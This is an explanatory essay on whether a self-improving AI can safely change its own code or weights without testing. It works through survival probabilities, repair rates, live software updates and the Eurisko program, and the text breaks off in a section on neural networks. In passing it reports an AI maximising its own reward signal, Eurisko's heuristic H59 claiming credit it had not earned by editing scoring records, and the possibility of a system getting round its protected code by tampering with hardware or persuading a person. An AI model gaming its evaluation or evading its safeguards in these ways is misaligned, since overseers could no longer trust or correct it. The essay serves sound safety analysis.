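# Can a self-improving AI change itself without experimenting?

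## The argument that every self-change must be right the first time

A self-improving AI changes its own workings to perform better. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any human at designing machines could design one better still, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe still rest on some version of this idea. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, summarises the usual reasoning that greater capability helps with almost any goal, so an AI that could improve itself would do so repeatedly until nobody could control it. But each round has to produce a system that still works and can carry out the next round. It is less obvious that a system could do this without ever trying a change out.

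Suppose a program has three parts. One does the program's ordinary work, one drafts rewrites of the program, and an evaluator reads each draft and installs it if it estimates that the rewritten program would perform better than the current one. The evaluator installs a draft that replaces it with a faster evaluator, but the new code has a bug that reverses the comparison between the two estimates. The new evaluator then installs drafts that would make the program worse and discards drafts that would make it better.

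Nothing visible happens at first, because the part that does the ordinary work has not changed. Then the new evaluator accepts one harmful draft after another. The drafting part may find the mistake when it rereads the code and write a correct repair, but the new evaluator discards the repair because it would make the program better.

A human programmer would probably find this fault in minutes by running the new evaluator on old drafts whose quality she already knew. Without that test, there is no higher-level component to catch the evaluator's mistake. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) credits the researcher Hugo de Garis with the more general point that a self-improving system has trouble assessing changes to its top-level structures because no higher module evaluates them.

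### Terms

Here, self-modification means any change a system makes to its own code, weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), memory, goals or procedure for improving itself. Yampolskiy uses the word only for changes that disguise a program without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to evade detection software. Recursive self-improvement is repeated self-modification in which earlier improvements help produce later ones. Yampolskiy also requires that the system get better at improving itself, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

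A system can change itself in two ways. In-place replacement changes the running system part by part, as the program above did with its evaluator. With a parallel successor, the old version (the parent) builds and starts a complete new version (the child) beside itself, then hands over to it. Either way, a procedure called the acceptance check, such as the program's evaluator, must determine whether to adopt a proposed change. Goal preservation means that the changed system or successor pursues the same goals as the system that made the change.

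Experimentation includes testing, which means running the changed system on tasks; simulation, which means running it in a model of its surroundings; and revision, which means correcting a change after seeing its effects. The simplest form of revision is rollback, which restores an earlier saved version. A first-try change is made without any of these. Its effects first appear once it is in force, and there is no guarantee that it can be undone.

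Stephen Omohundro, writing on Self-Aware Systems (2007), defined a self-improving system as one that has models of its own program, hardware and logic, and that also learns from observing its own code as it runs. The system in this argument has those models, but because it cannot experiment, it cannot learn from observing its code run.

### Four kinds of fatal damage

Fatal damage is damage that the system cannot repair using only its own resources. A laptop that will not start after a bad update has suffered fatal damage in this sense, even if a technician can reinstall the operating system in an hour.

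The simplest error that a self-improving AI cannot repair is one that makes it halt. The program crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no process is left to fix it. Alexey Turchin's 2018 paper *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* describes a less obvious way this can happen, in which an AI gets access to its own reward signal, turns it up to the maximum and then does nothing more.

A system can also keep running but lose the ability to notice that anything is wrong. In a comment on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a draft paper by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, one reader imagined an AI that decides to overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi. The reader argued that this decision would not harm an AI that was unable to modify itself. An AI that could carry it out would have no beliefs left with which to detect the loss.

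Sometimes a system can still detect a fault but can no longer repair it. In the program with the reversed evaluator, the drafting part could write a correction but could not get it installed. An AI that had damaged its ability to write code, or locked itself out of its own files, would be stuck in much the same way.

A change in goals is probably the hardest kind of error to recognise from outside, because the system may work as well as it did before. Turchin notes that goals could drift when an AI has to re-encode them for a new architecture, and that the AI would not then correct the error, since it would be acting on the new goal. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) illustrates a standard reason to expect an AI to guard against this with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him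 want to kill people. But Gandhi has to know what the pill does. If he took it by mistake, he would presumably refuse an antidote, because it would work against his new goal. The paper sets a similar condition for an AI, which must correctly predict the results of its own modifications.

### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The system cannot try a change before adopting it, and has no assured way to take the change back afterwards.
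2. Some wrong changes are fatal.
3. Reasoning alone is not reliable enough to exclude every fatal change in advance.
4. Substantial improvement takes many changes.
5. In-place replacement and a parallel successor both expose the system to fatal damage.

Therefore a system that modifies itself unaided is likely to end in fatal damage.

The conclusion is about likelihood. The argument depends on a chance of fatal error, perhaps a small one, that recurs with each change in a long series. Nothing in the list makes disaster probable on any particular change.

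Premise 1 is a stipulation of the case, not a finding about AI, and current practice is nearly the reverse. Anthropic reported that its model Claude generated more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and that reviewing AI-generated code had become a bottleneck. So the argument alone cannot predict what will happen to existing systems. Anyone who wants to apply it has to show that a real system would be in the stipulated position for some change. A system might be in that position even when tests are available. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's project started from the view that statistical testing, such as an average score on a set of problems, is unsuitable for changes that could cause catastrophic failure, such as changes to code that affects how an AI represents or interprets its goals. If that view is right, a system with plenty of tests could still be making a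 first-try change whenever it changed that code.

The ban on revision is more artificial than the ban on testing. A system that survives a change will normally see some of its effects, and it would be odd if the system could never act on what it saw. Under a strict ban on revision, every change must be right the first time, because even a minor error is permanent. According to Yampolskiy, bugs that do not hurt performance are very hard to detect, and they may build on one another from generation to generation until the software malfunctions, misjudges its successors or breaks down completely.

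In a weaker version of the argument, the system can repair any damage it survives, so the only requirement is that no change be *fatally* wrong the first time. This version seems better to defend. It needs no special rule against revision, since fatal damage is by definition damage the system cannot repair, and it still supports the conclusion if the other premises hold.

Those other premises are claims about the world, and some are more certain than others. The claim that some wrong changes are fatal is hard to deny, because a single misplaced instruction can send a program into an endless loop. How common fatal changes are is less certain, and depends on which part of the system is changed. Turchin separates gradual changes, such as learning, added computing power and new subroutines, from radical changes to an AI's architecture, goals or main algorithm. He expects gradual changes to be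 safe for the AI, and radical ones to bring most of the gains in capability and most of the danger.

The main point in dispute seems to be whether reasoning is reliable enough. That depends on how often the reasoner makes mistakes, which surely differs from one reasoner to another. Human programmers make mistakes constantly, but mathematicians who use proof-checking software can become extremely confident in a long argument without running any experiments, and an AI might be able to do the same for its own code.

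Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a self-modifying AI may need to make a million changes to itself in a row without catastrophic effects. They used the million as an illustration and did not derive it. Yampolskiy leaves open how many fundamental improvements a system could make, and counts a system capable of only one as the most trivial case. If one rewrite could deliver most of the benefit, the system would face the risk only once, and the argument would be much weaker.

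The argument needs the premise about the two routes because, if building a child carried no danger, a cautious system could always choose that route and leave its own code alone. Turchin describes the choice as a trade-off between the risk of halting and the risk of conflict between two AIs. The argument does not cover abilities that a system gains without modifying itself, by acquiring faster processors or by writing a separate tool for a task.

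### Improving at all, and improving safely

People discussing self-improvement often don't distinguish whether a system could improve itself without any experiments from whether it could do so safely.

Some improvement is possible without experiments. An optimising compiler rewrites programs to run faster by applying rules that should leave their output unchanged, and a programmer can feed such a compiler its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass yields an improvement of perhaps 20 per cent, the second yields 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is no further gain. The prospects look worse for more ambitious changes. Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, whose work Yampolskiy reviews, insist that a self-programming system has to experiment, because they regard proofs of correctness as intractable.

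It can also be hard to tell whether a change has helped. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 per cent gain in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old version and the new. Even that seems low, because the score he gives as an example, 5,050 wins to 4,950, is only one standard deviation from an even result, and luck alone would often produce it. A system that could not play those games might reason its way to a better chess program, but if the gain was small, it would have little way to know the program was better.

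None of this settles the question of safety. A system whose untested changes never helped or hurt would not improve, but it would keep running. Another system might make forty real improvements by reasoning alone and then ruin its acceptance check with the forty-first change. The five premises concern the second system, so it is not enough to reply that a very intelligent AI could work out improvements by reasoning alone. Even if it could, it would also need to recognise every fatal mistake among the changes that looked like improvements, which is a different skill and may require a much lower error rate.

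### Whose first try

Yudkowsky uses a similar phrase, "first critical try", for a different problem, which human developers face. He argues that the first time anyone runs an AI capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, its developers must already have got those goals right, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. In the argument about self-modification, the AI itself makes the attempt, repeats it with every change instead of making it only once, and risks its own working order and existing goals.

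Either problem can arise without the other. A laboratory could get only one try at building a dangerous AI even if that AI never alters itself. A weak program that rewrites its own evaluator on an isolated machine may be unable to correct a mistake, but the laboratory would lose little work and could try again. Both problems arise when a powerful AI with good goals makes a change that alters those goals.

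### Where the argument comes from

No single work in this literature states the argument in exactly this form. Its oldest part is the hope that an AI could change itself by deduction and so avoid the gamble. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* mentions deductive self-improvement that has a near 100 per cent probability of success and keeps some chosen property of the system fixed. Yudkowsky warns that programmers could still choose the wrong property. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared self-modification to computer chip design, where engineers could prove a design correct only by combining human intelligence with algorithms. He suggested that an AI with a similar combination of abilities might verify its steps so reliably that its goals stayed stable through a large number of self-modifications.

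The argument rests on a contrast drawn in a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues. An AI that fails with a tactic can update its model of the world and try again, but a long series of code changes must not include even one catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later stated the requirement more exactly, saying that the total probability of catastrophic failure should have no significant component that arises independently at each self-modification. These writers were setting a standard for designers, and they looked to something like mathematical proof to meet it. They did not conclude that an AI without experiments would probably destroy itself.

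Yampolskiy comes nearer to that conclusion with his account of accumulating errors, though he lists it as one obstacle among many, alongside the physical limits of computers and several results from logic. He also allows for testing, since one of the two approaches to self-improvement he describes has the system engineer its own replacement and test it. The two routes and their dangers come from Turchin, who also assumes testing throughout. His parent AI has to check its child for bugs, the risk of halting and loyalty to the parent's values, and he considers testing the most time-consuming part of the process.

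The term "zero-shot reasoning" entered the discussion in 2018, meaning novel and complex reasoning that deserves high confidence without a trial run. It came with the claim that recursive self-improvement is very unlikely to be safe without such reasoning, which is close to premises 3 and 4 combined. But the concern was whether people could trust an AI and all its successors to keep human values, and the proposed response was to work out a formal theory of zero-shot reasoning before anyone built such an AI.

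## How the risk grows with the number of changes

A small chance of fatal damage at each change is enough for the argument if there are many changes. Suppose each change is fatal with the same probability p, independently of the others. The system then survives one change with probability 1 − p, two changes with probability (1 − p)^2, and n changes with probability (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1 per cent, the system has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving any particular change but only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. When p is small, the chance of surviving the whole series depends almost entirely on p times n, the expected number of fatal errors, and is about 37 per cent whenever that product is 1.

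| Chance that a change is fatal | Survival over 100 changes | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99% |

A 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 changes requires p to be about 0.00001, and the same chance over a million changes requires p to be about 0.00000001.

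### What repair does to the numbers

The formula does not account for recovery from errors. Let p be the chance that a change introduces a serious error, meaning one that would become fatal if it stayed in place, and let r be the share of serious errors that the system catches and repairs in time. The chance of surviving one change is then 1 − p(1 − r), and the chance of surviving n changes is (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

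If a system makes 1,000 changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, and repairs none of the errors, its chance of survival is 37 per cent. That chance rises to 90 per cent if the system repairs nine serious errors in ten, and to 99 per cent if it repairs 99 in 100. Repairing 99 errors in 100 helps exactly as much as making a hundredth as many. A large part of the calculated risk over 1,000 changes therefore comes from assuming that the system never repairs its errors.

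Over a million changes, though, a system that repairs 99 in 100 serious errors still has only a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving. To get back to 99 per cent, it would have to repair all but one in 100,000 of those errors.

r also has an upper limit, because some errors damage the code that makes repairs. If one serious error in 20 disables that code, r cannot exceed 95 per cent, however well the system fixes other errors. Only something outside the damaged code, such as an automatic return to a saved version, could raise r above that limit.

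### Surviving an endless series

If p stays the same, the system cannot survive an endless series of changes, because its chance of surviving n changes, (1 − p)^n, approaches zero as n grows. But p could shrink as the system improves. If errors are independent and no single change is certain to be fatal, the system has some chance of surviving forever if and only if the values of p for all the changes add up to a finite total.

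Suppose the first change carries a 1 per cent risk of fatal damage, and each later change carries that risk divided by the square of its number, so the second carries a quarter of it and the third a ninth. The risks add up to about 1.6 per cent, and the chance of surviving the endless series is about 98.4 per cent. If the risk falls more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 1 per cent, the total grows without limit and fatal damage is eventually certain. But the chance of survival would drop to 50 per cent only after roughly 10^30 changes. A system can therefore fail the condition for endless survival and still be safe for any number of changes it could make.

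Improving the system may not reduce p. A system that reasons better should make fewer mistakes, but it may also be harder to understand. Yampolskiy suggests that understanding a more complex system may take exponentially more intelligence, so a system that could analyse itself completely at the start might lose that ability as it improves.

An engineer can also impose a falling limit on the risk of each change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) describes a way to do this, adapted from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it has a formal proof that the rewrite is beneficial. The new method requires statistical evidence instead of proof, and gives each decision a share of a finite error budget. If the statistical tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the system stays below a level the user picks. The errors don't have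 to be independent, because the chance of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. But the method needs test results, which the system in the argument cannot get, and the demonstration on a small pool of candidates was too short to check the error rate over a long series.

### The cost of accepting fewer bad changes

A system can always reduce the risk from changing itself by rejecting more changes, and it eliminates that risk if it rejects them all. In the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) examines whether a system could keep its total risk finite and still go on improving.

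In Scrivens's model, a system proposes changes to its own parameters one at a time, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. A fully reliable decision would require exhaustive simulation or a formal proof, so the gate uses a less demanding method and classifies each change from a few measured features. The gate is fairly close to an acceptance check that cannot run experiments.

Scrivens sets two conditions for an endless series of changes. The probabilities that the gate accepts each change if it is unsafe (δ) must have a finite sum, which bounds the total risk. The probabilities that it accepts each change if it is safe (the true positive rate, or TPR) must have an infinite sum, so that the system never runs out of accepted improvements.

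Under the main theorem, a classifier cannot meet both conditions if δ falls at least as fast as 1/n^a, where n is the number of the change and a is some exponent above 1. At each step, TPR is at most C × δ^β, where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. TPR therefore goes to zero as δ does, because safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the gate measures, and the gate can reject nearly all the unsafe ones only by rejecting most of the safe ones that resemble them. If safe changes are not too easy to distinguish from unsafe ones, Scrivens can choose β close enough to 1 that the TPRs also have a finite sum.

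Scrivens gives figures for a finite series, assuming that the safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart and that the δ's add up to 1. Over 100 proposals, the TPRs of the best possible classifier add up to about 9. Over a million, they add up to only about 87, whereas a gate that passed half of all safe changes would reach 500,000. A δ total of 1 is not especially strict. If every proposal were unsafe and every unsafe change fatal, the system would have the same 37 per cent chance of survival as before. If one proposal in ten were unsafe, its chance of survival would be about 90 per cent.

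Scrivens avoids this problem by verifying changes instead of classifying them. In his basic example, a robot controller keeps a known distance from every obstacle, and its path can shift only by a known amount for a given change in its parameters. Any change too small to move the path into an obstacle is safe, so the gate can accept all such changes with no false acceptances. Scrivens also tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and all 50 random changes he sampled inside the permitted region were safe. But "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. He had also estimated the size of the region from samples, so the guarantee depends on that estimate being accurate.

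The permitted region around one verified starting point is also small. Scrivens calculates from mathematically derived limits that it has room for about three and a half training steps on GPT-2 and about two on a model with 7 billion parameters. To go further, the system would have to verify a new starting point. The 500,000 figure counts accepted changes but doesn't measure how much each one improves the system, so it probably overstates what verification would achieve.

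Scrivens lists several cases that the theorem does not cover. Safe and unsafe changes may be perfectly distinguishable, or the system may operate so far from danger that no available change is unsafe. The theorem also assumes parameters that vary continuously, as a neural network's weights do, so it may not apply to edits of source code. If δ falls only slightly faster than 1/n, the best classifier may meet both conditions, although the ceiling for finite series still holds. Scrivens contradicts this last exception in an appendix, claiming that meeting both conditions is impossible for every finite total risk, based on a bound that grows with the number of steps. The main theorem does not depend on that appendix, but the contradiction is a reason to treat this single-author preprint with some caution until others have checked it.

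### Errors with a common cause

The survival formula treats the risk of each change as independent of the others, but real mistakes often have a common cause, such as a false belief about how part of the system works.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a blind spot that makes 1 per cent of its changes fatal, and a 90 per cent chance that it never makes a fatal change. The average risk per change is 0.1 per cent, the same as in the first example. But the chance of surviving 1,000 changes is 90 per cent instead of 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving a million is still 90 per cent. When we are unsure which p applies to the whole series, the chance of survival is always at least as high as the formula gives for the average p.

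Yudkowsky and Herreshoff valued proof for a similar reason. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a proof is as strong as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, each step adds no significant risk. False axioms could be disastrous, but the system would face that risk only once, however many changes it made.

A system with a possible blind spot might try to learn from its record of past changes. In the example, surviving 500 changes would cut the probability of the blind spot from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. This reasoning works only if the system would have noticed any damage. If change 200 had altered its goals, the system might still count all 500 changes as successes.

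Common causes are much worse for repair. If two checks each miss one serious error in 100 and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. If they share a blind spot, they may both miss the same one in 100, in which case the second check adds nothing. A system that checks its own work is likely to have this problem, because the beliefs that led to a mistake will also make the faulty code look right. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety problems in self-improving systems, points out that blind spots can also get worse. If a system revises its evaluator using outputs that the evaluator selected earlier, each round may reinforce the evaluator's existing blind spots. The survey raises this as a possibility and does not report a measured rate.

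### Harmless bugs that build up

Earlier errors can also make later ones more dangerous. Yampolskiy compares the hidden bugs that build up in self-improving software to mutations in living things.

Suppose one change in 100 leaves behind a harmless bug, and each such bug adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk that each later change is fatal. The system then has about a 62 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 changes, but only about a 15 per cent chance of surviving 2,000, because the later changes are made when there are more hidden faults. If the risk per change were constant and gave the same 62 per cent over 1,000 changes, the chance of surviving 2,000 would be 38 per cent. The independent formula would be too optimistic for such a system if someone had estimated p from its early changes.

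The numbers here are invented, and Yampolskiy does not estimate how fast bugs accumulate. The comparison with mutations is also imperfect. In a population, harmful mutations tend to die out with the individuals that carry them, but a single AI changing itself is not part of a population. However, an AI can reread its code to look for old mistakes, which no organism can do with its genes.

Gong and colleagues describe how a similar build-up could happen in AI agents that keep notes between tasks. An agent writes an inaccurate summary of something it did, then turns the summary into a reusable skill. The skill appears to work, which makes the original mistake look correct. They warn that someone who examines only the latest update may miss this harm.

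### Slightly imperfect choices

Even without random accidents, small imperfections can do great damage over time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent that at each step chooses an action and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) it will follow at the next step. The agent can therefore rewrite itself completely at any time. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that this ability does not harm a perfectly rational agent.

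Tětek and colleagues considered four imperfections. The agent might make choices slightly worse than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function (the numerical statement of its goals), have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or care too little about the future. They proved that only imperfect choices can make the worst-case loss grow over time, and that the growth can be exponential.

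The result depends on discounting, which means giving less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward counts for 1 per cent less with each step of delay. If an agent can earn at most 1 per step, its expected future reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100. If the agent's choices at the start lose it at most ε, as judged at the start, the loss at a later step can be much larger. A loss at step t is multiplied by γ^(t − 1) when judged from the start, so the actual loss at that step can be as large as ε/γ^(t − 1), up to the maximum of 100. With ε at 0.01, the agent could be losing 1 point out of 100 by about step 460 and all 100 by about step 920.

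Their proof includes an agent that does this. It switches from one policy to the next and acts well until a distant step, after which it acts badly forever. The bad period is so far away that it hardly counts when judged from the start.

An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals or beliefs doesn't get worse in this way, because it never adopts a policy that is worse by its own standards. But its loss can be large from the start. With the same discount factor and an error of 0.01 in its beliefs, the upper bound on its loss is 99.5 points out of 100, and the worst-case loss is at least half of that.

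For an AI that cannot experiment, the main risk is overlooking a mistake in its new code. That seems to count as imperfect choice, because an agent in the model knows exactly which policy it is adopting and can be wrong only about the world. So the milder result for imperfect knowledge probably doesn't help such an AI.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly. They assume that nobody can correct the agent and that it can modify itself without limit. The theorem therefore gives no value for p, but it shows that limiting the size of each error does not guarantee good behaviour in the long run.

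### Most errors are not fatal

The alarming numbers from the survival formula may overstate the risk, because most programming mistakes leave a program running but make it slower, less accurate or wrong in some unusual case. The p in the formula is the chance that a change contains an error multiplied by the chance that the error is fatal, so it could be far smaller than the error rate (measured rates of first-try error come later).

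If 5 per cent of changes contain an error and one error in 1,000 is fatal, then p is 0.005 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 changes is about 95 per cent. The reply therefore works well for a series of that length, but not for a million changes, which a system would have practically no chance of surviving. For a system to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million changes at the same error rate, no more than one error in five million could be fatal.

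Scrivens's GPT-2 test slightly supports the reply. He also tried 100 random changes outside the permitted region, and only 8 pushed the model's perplexity over the limit. But the changes affected only a small set of added weights, equal to about 0.12 per cent of the model, and none of them altered anything like an acceptance check.

The reply is weaker under a strict ban on revision. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 1,000 changes would leave about 50 permanent faults. If some of those faults made the system worse at reasoning, its error rate on later changes would rise.

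In the reply, every change also carries the same risk, but an error in a file-sorting routine is much less likely to be fatal than an error in the acceptance check. Suppose a system makes 990 routine changes, each with a one in a million chance of being fatal, and ten changes to its acceptance check, each with a 1 per cent chance. It has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all 1,000 changes, and nearly all of the risk comes from the ten changes to the acceptance check.

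## Replacing parts of a running system

The danger of a change depends on how the system puts it into effect, as well as on which part it alters.

With in-place replacement, the system writes a new version of one of its parts while the rest keeps working. It then has to stop using the old part, convert any data that part left in memory, connect the new part to everything that relied on the old one, and carry on. Any of these steps can be fatal even if the new code has no mistakes. Building a successor beside the original avoids most of them but requires having two systems.

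### Code that changes while it runs

A processor keeps a pointer to the instruction it will execute next. Turchin argues that a program could crash if it changes the lines where that pointer is. The processor might carry out the first half of an old routine and then the second half of its replacement. The program cannot look up where the pointer is, because the pointer will have moved by the time the lookup finishes. At best it can identify which large section of its code is running.

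Turchin concludes that a program cannot literally rewrite its own code, because one piece of code must do the rewriting while another piece changes. He expects an AI to edit a copy of itself and then restart from that copy.

This conclusion is too strong. A routine that overwrites itself halfway through a task risks failing, but one routine can replace a second, and the new second routine can then replace the first. This would replace all the original code without stopping the program. Some programming languages support this directly. Erlang, which Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, can hold both the old and new versions of a module in memory, so a process can finish a job in the old code before it moves to the new code.

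Programmers call replacing code in a running program dynamic software updating. An, Ma and colleagues (2015) write in *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* that changing a running program is not difficult in itself, because ordinary computers store code in the same way as data. The updater halts the program, translates its state into one the new version can use, and starts the new version from there. The hard part is choosing when to halt the program. A common rule is to wait until the part being replaced is quiescent, which roughly means that it is idle and nothing else is halfway through an exchange with it.

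Their main example is a small system in which a client gets a security token from an authentication component and uses it to send a request to a server. The server has the authentication component verify the token, reads a database and replies. An engineer then replaces the authentication component with one that uses stronger encryption and cannot verify tokens issued by the old one. If the swap happens after the client gets its token but before the server verifies it, the system deadlocks. The swap is safe at four of the six stages in the cycle.

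The authentication component in this example is not always safe to replace, because a client may already hold a token. Examining the component alone would not reveal this problem, since it has no memory of its own to convert. An and colleagues therefore model the program's surroundings as well as the program, and they generate a monitor that tracks recent exchanges and allows the update only at a safe stage. The monitor does not test the new code, so even a system that could not experiment might use one.

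The pointer problem is therefore mostly a problem of timing. A system could solve it by reasoning if it knew accurately what all its parts were doing, but that knowledge may be hard to get. An and colleagues assume that the old and new versions are each correct on their own and that someone has supplied correct models of the program, its surroundings and its requirements. In 2015 they wrote that engineers rarely used dynamic updating, because it risked misbehaviour that neither version would show alone. Linux distributors now routinely offer live patches that fix security faults in a running operating system, but human engineers write those patches and test them before release.

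### Old data and parts that disagree

New code can also misinterpret data that old code stored. Suppose an evaluator stores its confidence in each draft as a percentage, and its replacement expects a number between 0 and 1. Each would work correctly with its own data, but the replacement reads a stored 3 per cent as 3, which is above the maximum of 1, and so installs drafts in which the old evaluator had very little confidence.

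The updater can similarly start the new version at the wrong point in the program. In another example from An and colleagues, a new version of the client adds an entry to a log after each request. If the old client has not yet sent a request, but the updater starts the new client at the point just after one, the new client writes its log entry and then waits forever for a reply.

Two parts can each be sound but make incompatible assumptions. Suppose a system rewrites its planner to rely on the memory manager to free unused memory, and rewrites the memory manager to rely on the planner to do it. Each new part works with the old version of the other. When the two new parts run together, neither frees unused memory, so the system eventually runs out and halts.

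McCamant and Ernst (2003), in *Predicting Problems Caused by Component Upgrades*, point out that upgrading a component can help one program and harm another, depending on how each uses it. They developed an automatic technique that looks for such problems before anyone installs the component or runs tests on the whole system. A self-modifying AI would have to make a similar check for every part that interacts with the one it is changing, and a part such as its memory might interact with nearly all the others.

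No method can find every fault of this kind. *A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) defines a change to a running program as valid if, roughly, the program ends up in a state that the new version could have reached by itself. The paper shows that validity is undecidable in general, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and every change. This is related to the problem of predicting whether a program will ever stop. If a change causes trouble only when the program reaches a certain line, judging the change requires working out whether the program ever reaches that line, and no algorithm can do that for all programs.

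A system doesn't need to judge every possible change. Gupta and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee validity for programs written in a procedural language, one in which a program consists of step-by-step routines. A system could make only the changes that meet these conditions, though it would then reject some that would have been fine. But validity here means only that the running program switches to the new version properly, so a valid update will still install a bug, such as a reversed comparison, if the new version contains one.

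### Eurisko

Eurisko was one of the earliest programs to modify itself in place. Douglas Lenat began planning it in 1976 and developed it at Stanford. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as the rule that an operation with many past successes is worth generalising. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could examine, alter or create another. It also stored its main control loop in that form, so it could rewrite the procedure it used to choose what to do next.

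Eurisko is best known for designing fleets of imaginary warships that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that it experimented by running some 10,000 simulated battles before its first win. It also kept records of how each heuristic performed and dropped some that did badly.

Even so, Eurisko's changes to itself often went wrong. According to Johnson, some new heuristics did little more than trigger themselves, which put the program into an infinite loop. As a partial defence, it recorded how long each of its functions usually took and could detect when one ran for unusually long.

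A heuristic called H59 was harder to deal with. Eurisko gave every concept a score for its worth, and H59's quickly rose to 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and so shared the credit without doing any useful work. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have tampered with any safeguard he wrote in the same way. He eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

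Another heuristic, itself created by Eurisko, was that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Eurisko happened to delete this one early, which stopped the deletions. Lenat put this down to luck. If Eurisko had deleted the heuristics in a different order, it might have lost much of what it had learned before reaching this one.

Eurisko also edited some of its ordinary code. It was written in Lisp, which has two tests for whether things are the same. EQUAL compares the contents of two structures, while EQ is quicker and checks only whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, which is true, and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. This occasionally helped, but most of the substitutions caused bugs. Eurisko also discovered atoms, the indivisible items of Lisp, and began overwriting part of their internal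 records. Lenat says that this destroyed the program's environment, and that it was hard to stop Eurisko from doing it once it had the ability.

The worst results came from changes to the control loop. Lenat had made the loop editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but he reports that its attempts to modify its own control code "always resulted in bugs". He blames the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. The failures may therefore be due more to Eurisko's weaknesses than to in-place replacement, and a system that could program well might do much better.

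The human contribution was large. During the work on the war game, Lenat left Eurisko running overnight and went through the results each morning, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win. But he describes the errors he caught as ones that would have wasted a great deal of time before Eurisko corrected them, so he seems to have expected the program to find at least some of them without him. His morning visits do not prove that it would have broken down without them. Nearly everything known about these episodes comes from Lenat, who kept the source code private during his lifetime. Others got a recovered copy running only in 2024.

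Eurisko did better when its heuristics consisted of smaller pieces. Each early heuristic had one long block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and changing either block usually ruined the heuristic. Lenat gradually divided these blocks into many short entries, each with a known format and purpose, and the average length of a piece fell from 60 lines to 3. The same methods of altering heuristics then produced useful ones much more often. Lenat compares a large program to thousands of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", where a random change is likely to cause an error.

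### The part that judges the others

H59 is a real example of the problem de Garis raised, that a system has nothing above its top-level structures to assess changes to them. H59 made a useless heuristic look like one of the best by altering the records used for scoring, without changing the scoring rule. To protect its acceptance check, a system must therefore also protect the information that the check uses.

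Lenat responded by preventing the system from changing some of its code. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system needs sections that never change, such as its goals or the module that verifies changes. He compares them to stretches of DNA that have stayed almost the same across many species.

Protecting the acceptance check in this way would remove the most dangerous changes from the series. But the protected code has to be right from the start, because the system cannot correct it later. It may also limit later improvements. As the system gets better at designing changes, it will propose some that the original check is too simple to evaluate, and the check must then either reject them or accept them without determining what they do. The protection also fails if the system can get around it, for example by tampering with the hardware or persuading a person to change the code.

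### Neural networks

Many current AI systems keep most of their abilities in the weights of a neural network, not in code. The pointer problem hardly arises for them, because a system can change the weights between one computation and the next. But the parts of a network are much harder to separate than the parts of a program. The same weights may contribute to arithmetic, grammar and the tone of an answer, so a change meant for one of these can disturb the others.

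Some weights also matter far more than the rest. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The model's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from about 70 to about 35 per cent, and it could no longer write sensible text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

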